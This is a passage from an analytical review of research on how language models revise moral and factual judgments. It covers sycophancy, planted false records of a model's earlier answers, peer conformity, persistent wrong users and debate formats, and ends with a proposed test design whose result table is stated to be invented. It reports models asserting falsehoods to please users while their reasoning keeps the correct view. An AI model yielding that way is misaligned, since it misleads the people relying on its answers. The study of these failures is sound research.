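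The models' answers were fairly sensitive to wording even without an opposing argument. The researchers reworded 16 of the dilemmas in two ways, and the five models they checked gave the same most likely answer to all three versions only 50% to 75% of the time. The ranking of the dilemmas stayed much the same, so most of these changes were probably small, but a study that counted each one as a change of mind would find many.

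### Who is supposed to hold the view

In the second experiment, the researchers picked an answer the model had not preferred and falsely told it that the model itself, the user, or another AI had given that answer earlier. They gave no argument for the answer. The first three columns below show how often the model then preferred this answer to its real one. The last column covers all versions of the experiment and shows how many of the adopted answers the model kept after a counterargument.

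| Model | Its own previous answer | The user's | Another AI's | Survived a counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 18% | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 47% |

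Every model followed its own supposed record at least as often as it followed the user, and in GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max the difference was large. This suggests that the models did not change their answers mainly to please users. In a smaller test with four models, the word "your" accounted for most of the effect. Anyone who can insert a false line into a model's history could exploit this effect, though it was much weaker in the last five models in the table.

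In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the models to "consider" the planted position and evaluate it carefully. GPT-5.4 chose that position 85% of the time, compared with 12% when the position was presented as its own earlier answer. The other four models in the lower part of the table showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4 may have taken the sentence as an order to answer from that position, in which case its answer doesn't show a change in its moral judgment.

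To test whether adopted answers lasted, the researchers asked again, repeating the line with the planted answer and adding an argument for the model's original view. Between 26% and 86% of the adopted answers persisted. Wang and Koch see this as path dependence, because the model keeps an answer it would not have given without the false record. But the second request was a separate call, so the repeated line may have produced the planted answer again, whether or not the model had adopted it before. A stronger test would keep the model's own reply in the conversation, tell the model that the record was false, and check whether it still gave the planted answer.

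### How many peers agree

In the third experiment, one copy of a model gave its verdict, and three other copies argued for positions the researchers had assigned. The first copy then judged again. The table shows how often the probability of its original answer fell below 50%. The researchers left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because repeated sampling would have cost too much.

| Peers for and against | Five more capable models | Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 |
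|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 0 against | 15% | 26% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 9% | 40% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 7% | 69% |
| 0 for, 3 against | 42% | 92% |

The two weaker models lost confidence steadily as opposition grew. The others usually held their position against a majority if they had one ally, but gave way much more often when everyone disagreed with them. People in classic conformity experiments behaved similarly.

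Oddly, the more capable models abandoned their answers more often with three supporters than with one supporter and two opponents. Having an ally among opponents might strengthen a model's resistance, but the way abandonment was measured could also explain the result. Supporters only had to be on the same side of the scale as the model, so three peers arguing for 7 could pull it from 5 to 7. This would count as abandoning its answer, although its verdict had only become stronger.

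Agreement among people who have judged a case independently is some evidence for their view, so Wang and Koch go too far when they write that the number of people who hold a view isn't evidence for it. Three copies of one model with assigned positions are not independent, but the first copy wasn't told the positions had been assigned. Whether it was reasonable for that copy to give way depends on the information available to it.

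### Following users and following good sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, take the same approach to factual questions. They hold that when a model changes its answer, we should judge the change by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless claim is sometimes true. They see sycophancy as a failure of a generally useful ability to revise answers in response to new information, in which the model gives the user's word more weight than it deserves.

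In one study, researchers gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a particular answer was correct, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed users. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models behaved much the same whether they expected the user or only an independent grader to see their answer, which is hard to explain if they were mainly seeking the user's approval.

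The most important comparison is between two of Anthropic's models.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test with only the first column would rank Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5, but the second column shows that Opus 5 seldom changed its answer at all. Half of the questions were ones the model had got wrong, paired with a correct claim, and the other half were ones it had got right, paired with an incorrect claim. A model that always followed the claim would end up right half the time, and so would one that never did. We want a large difference between the columns, but the gap is only 6 percentage points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5.

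Attempts to reduce sycophancy had the same problem. Telling the models not to defer to the user reduced both their sycophancy and their responsiveness to credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the leading models). Shapira and colleagues then searched two small open models for the 1,000 numerical weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

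### Whether this carries over to moral questions

The result very likely carries over to moral revisions that depend on factual reports, as many do. A model that rejects a mechanic's report that the brakes failed will keep blaming the driver, even if its moral principles are sound. Training it to ignore mistaken users could make this problem worse.

It is less clear what happens when a user disputes a principle. A prompt can describe a reference work as right 90% of the time about chemistry, but there is no agreed record of who has been right about trolley problems. A good argument can still support revising a moral judgment, regardless of who makes it. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive approval of users' moral views or personal judgments, so removing factual sycophancy might leave that approval unchanged.

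Wang and Koch compared moral and factual questions directly, but with only 17 factual items and four models. On the factual items, distance had no reliable effect in three of the models, and they conclude that the effect of distance is specific to moral judgment. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. They kept only items on which every model already strongly favoured the right answer, and most of the models then hardly moved at any distance, which left little room for them to move less for distant positions. The factual questions also had only two possible answers, so it is unclear what arguing for a position in the middle of the scale would mean. A fairer comparison would match moral and factual questions by how confident the model was at the start.

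### What happens in a longer conversation

A longer discussion may change a model's judgment when a single reply would not. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. The models chose between two opposing statements before and after debating. After ten rounds, GPT-5 changed sides in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B in about 25%. GPT-5 changed sides in 72.7% of cases when the other model tried to persuade it by giving it information instead of debating freely.

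With two options, a model that chose at random each time would change its answer half the time, so GPT-5's answer after a debate was a poor guide to its answer before. But the result doesn't show that a long conversation by itself has this effect. Geng and colleagues did not compare the debates with equally long conversations about something else, and the main figures don't subtract changes that would have occurred if the question had just been repeated. They also pooled the moral dilemmas with the safety requests, and chose questions on which different models often disagree, where answers may be easier to change. Some of the arguments may also have been good reasons to change an answer.

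GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers to political questions after doing its own research on related topics, so it doesn't change its answers at random on every subject. Reading had a larger effect, with Grok 4 changing 27.2% of its political answers after reading long texts with a political slant. In a smaller test, the researchers removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each question from conservative texts, and Grok 4 changed its answers just as often. The general slant of the text seems to have been enough to change its answers, which is a poor reason to revise a view on a particular policy.

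Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested whether a user who is wrong can make a model give in by continuing to argue. Another language model played the user, invented a new challenge after each reply, and never conceded. The researchers used 100 questions that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype about a group. They counted a model as giving in only when it asserted the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth.

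| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

All four models resisted ethical pressure better than factual pressure. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models specifically not to endorse stereotypes but don't train them in the same way to defend ordinary facts. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how the study defined giving in. One model told the user not to believe that everyone in a certain country was a thief, but to *act* as if they were. The researchers recorded that advice as discriminatory but not as giving in, so a model could keep its stated principle, give bad advice, and still count as having resisted.

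The rates in the table could only rise over time, because each conversation ended as soon as the model gave way. A model with a constant 4% chance of giving way to each of the 24 challenges would do so in about 62% of conversations, even if the pressure had no cumulative effect. Claude Sonnet 5 became less likely to give way as the conversations went on. In conversations about false facts, it gave way by turn 10 in 20 of the 58 where it had held out through turn 5, but by turn 25 in only 2 of the 28 where it had held out through turn 20.

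In most cases where researchers could see a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position when the model gave in to the user. This suggests that the user had not convinced the model. Models weakened their answers after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 22% of plain disagreements, though the simulated user chose when to use each tactic.

The user in this test is always wrong, so a model that never changes its answer gets the best possible score. A version of Olmo 3 without the usual training for conversation came close, changing its answer on only 8% of the stereotype questions, largely because it kept repeating the same reply. The researchers recognised this and left this version out of their later analyses.

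### When models debate each other

Whether a model changes its verdict also depends on how the conversation is organised. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 quarrels from the same Reddit forum they used in their test of irrelevant edits. They chose the posts on which human commenters had disagreed most. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's answers and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the other, they took turns.

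When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini, while the other two models changed their verdicts in 28% to 41% of theirs. The gap was wider on the 339 posts where GPT-4.1 and Claude disagreed at first. Claude changed its verdict on 282 of these (83%), and GPT-4.1 on 31 (9%).

GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed on 66% of posts when they answered independently. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 seemed to conform to Claude's answers. It agreed immediately almost 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed immediately only about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 spoke first.

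GPT-4.1 therefore seems easy to influence before it gives a verdict but hard to influence afterward. A model that speaks second and agrees hasn't revised its verdict, because it had not yet given one in that conversation. But its verdict on the same quarrel still depends on who speaks first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so some changes on individual posts will be noise, but chance can't explain differences this large across 1,000 posts.

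If a test uses only one format, the same model could appear stubborn or too compliant, depending on the format. When the researchers told the models to value agreement as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often but did not reach agreement more often.

### Dilemmas that change at every step

Researchers can also study how a judgment develops by changing the case during the conversation. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built 3,302 five-step dilemmas for *The Staircase of Ethics*. In their illustration, you find a wallet when you badly need money. Then a stranger who doesn't seem familiar with the wallet says it is his, and then he threatens you with a knife. Nine models chose between two actions at each step, with the earlier steps and their own previous choices still in context. The researchers had labelled each action with a value, such as care or loyalty.

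Most preferences kept their direction across the five steps but changed in strength. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for fairness rose from 0.03 to 0.18. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for sanctity, which concerns purity, fell from 0.02 to −0.08, changing from a weak preference to a weak aversion.

These shifts don't show that the models revised a moral judgment. Handing a wallet to someone with a knife is a different act from handing it to someone who may have lost it, so a judge with fixed principles could treat them differently. Wu and colleagues describe their framework as path-dependent, but to measure path dependence they would have to present the same fifth step after different earlier steps. Their closest test compared models that saw the earlier steps with models that saw each step alone. They report that the models without the history focused more on care and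 were less consistent from one step to the next. This suggests that the earlier steps affect the models' responses, but it doesn't show whether they should.

### A test with six arms

None of these studies withdraws a fact after the model has used it, or presents the same facts in a different order. A complete test would do both, and would also measure how much verdicts change without new information. It would need six arms, each starting in a new session with the same case, here again the driver who hit a pedestrian. The model's first verdict is that he is to blame.

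| Arm | What happens next | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| No added turn | The researchers ask the original question in another new session | Stay the same |
| Neutral turn | The user asks for the verdict again | Stay the same |
| Bare disagreement | The user disagrees without giving a reason | Almost always stay the same |
| Relevant fact | The user reports that the brakes failed, and later that a mechanic had warned the driver | Change to "not to blame", then change back |
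| Fact withdrawn | The user reports that the brakes failed, and later that the report was about another car | Change to "not to blame", then return |
| Another order | The user reports the mechanic's warning first and the brake failure second | End where the relevant-fact arm ended |

The first arm measures how much the model's answers vary by chance. The second, a neutral turn that repeats the question, shows whether the model treats repetition as a hint that its answer was wrong. Researchers have to compare responses to disagreement with responses to this neutral turn, because both require the model to answer again. Even disagreement without an argument can be weak evidence, so a slight loss of confidence would be reasonable. To detect it, researchers should record a rating as well as a verdict.

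The order in the last arm must carry no information, so the user should explain that the facts come from a complete report and that a computer has shuffled them. The person who made the original report should also be the one who withdraws it. If a stranger contradicts the inspector who examined the brakes, the model has conflicting sources, and keeping its revised verdict may be sensible.

### What different results would mean

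The table shows invented results for six models, each tested on 100 cases that it first judged "to blame". The facts added to these cases play the same roles as the brakes and the warning. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the final verdict is "to blame". For the relevant-fact arm, the table shows the verdicts after the brake failure and after both facts separately.

| Model | No added turn | Neutral turn | Bare disagreement | Brakes failed | Brake report withdrawn | Brakes, then warning | Warning, then brakes |
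|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 94 | 90 | 10 | 93 | 88 | 87 |
| Q | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| R | 95 | 92 | 25 | 8 | 92 | 92 | 12 |
| S | 95 | 94 | 90 | 12 | 45 | 50 | 88 |
| T | 95 | 70 | 68 | 10 | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| U | 70 | 70 | 69 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Model P responds well. Its verdicts excuse the driver when the brakes fail, blame him again when the excuse no longer applies, and are nearly the same in both orders. Disagreement lowers its figure by 4 points compared with a neutral turn, but with 100 cases a difference that small could easily be chance. Researchers would need several hundred cases to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

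Model Q never changes its verdict. If the researchers had tested only bare disagreement and counted every change as sycophancy, Q would have looked better than P, with a score of 0% against 10%. Q also scores perfectly on the withdrawn fact and the change of order, because its verdict stays the same throughout. Only the brake failure test shows that Q doesn't revise its verdict when it should.

Model R's verdict usually follows the latest message. Bare disagreement reverses most of its verdicts, which is clear evidence of sycophancy. The model seems to handle the withdrawn report well only because the withdrawal came last and pointed toward blame. The effect of order shows this, since R blames the driver in 92% of cases when the warning comes last and in 12% when the brake failure comes last. A model that showed the same order effect but resisted bare disagreement would be giving recent facts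 too much weight without being sycophantic.

Model S resists disagreement and accepts a good excuse, so a test of only those two behaviors would rate it about as highly as P. But after the user withdraws the brake report as false, S blames the driver in only 45% of cases, compared with 95% when it never received the report. The withdrawn report still affects about half of its verdicts. This tendency to keep relying on earlier information also makes S too slow to blame the driver when the warning follows the brake failure.

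Model T changes its verdict in 30% of cases when the user asks again in the same conversation, compared with 5% when the question is repeated in a new session. It seems to treat a second request as a sign that its first answer was wrong. The rate rises by only 2 percentage points when the user also disagrees with the verdict, so calling T sycophantic would misdescribe the problem, and training it not to agree with users might not help.

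Model U changes its verdict after disagreement about as often as Model T does, but its verdict changes just as often in a new session. Its verdicts are noisy, and neither repeating the question nor giving the user's opinion affects them much. A majority vote over several sessions would probably help U but not T, because T's verdicts change for the same reason every time.

A real test should include as many cases that start with "not to blame" as with "to blame", with the messages reversed. Otherwise a model that becomes more lenient whenever a conversation continues could appear to be yielding to the user. The arms with two messages also need a control with two neutral turns, so that the effect of a longer conversation isn't mistaken for the effect of the facts.

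The researchers should also run half of the sessions without asking for a verdict between the two messages. GPT-4.1 rarely abandoned a verdict it had already given, and a similar tendency could explain why Model S kept excusing the driver after the report was withdrawn. If S went back to blaming him only in the sessions without that earlier verdict, the verdict would be the cause. If it still excused him in those sessions, the withdrawn report itself would be the cause.
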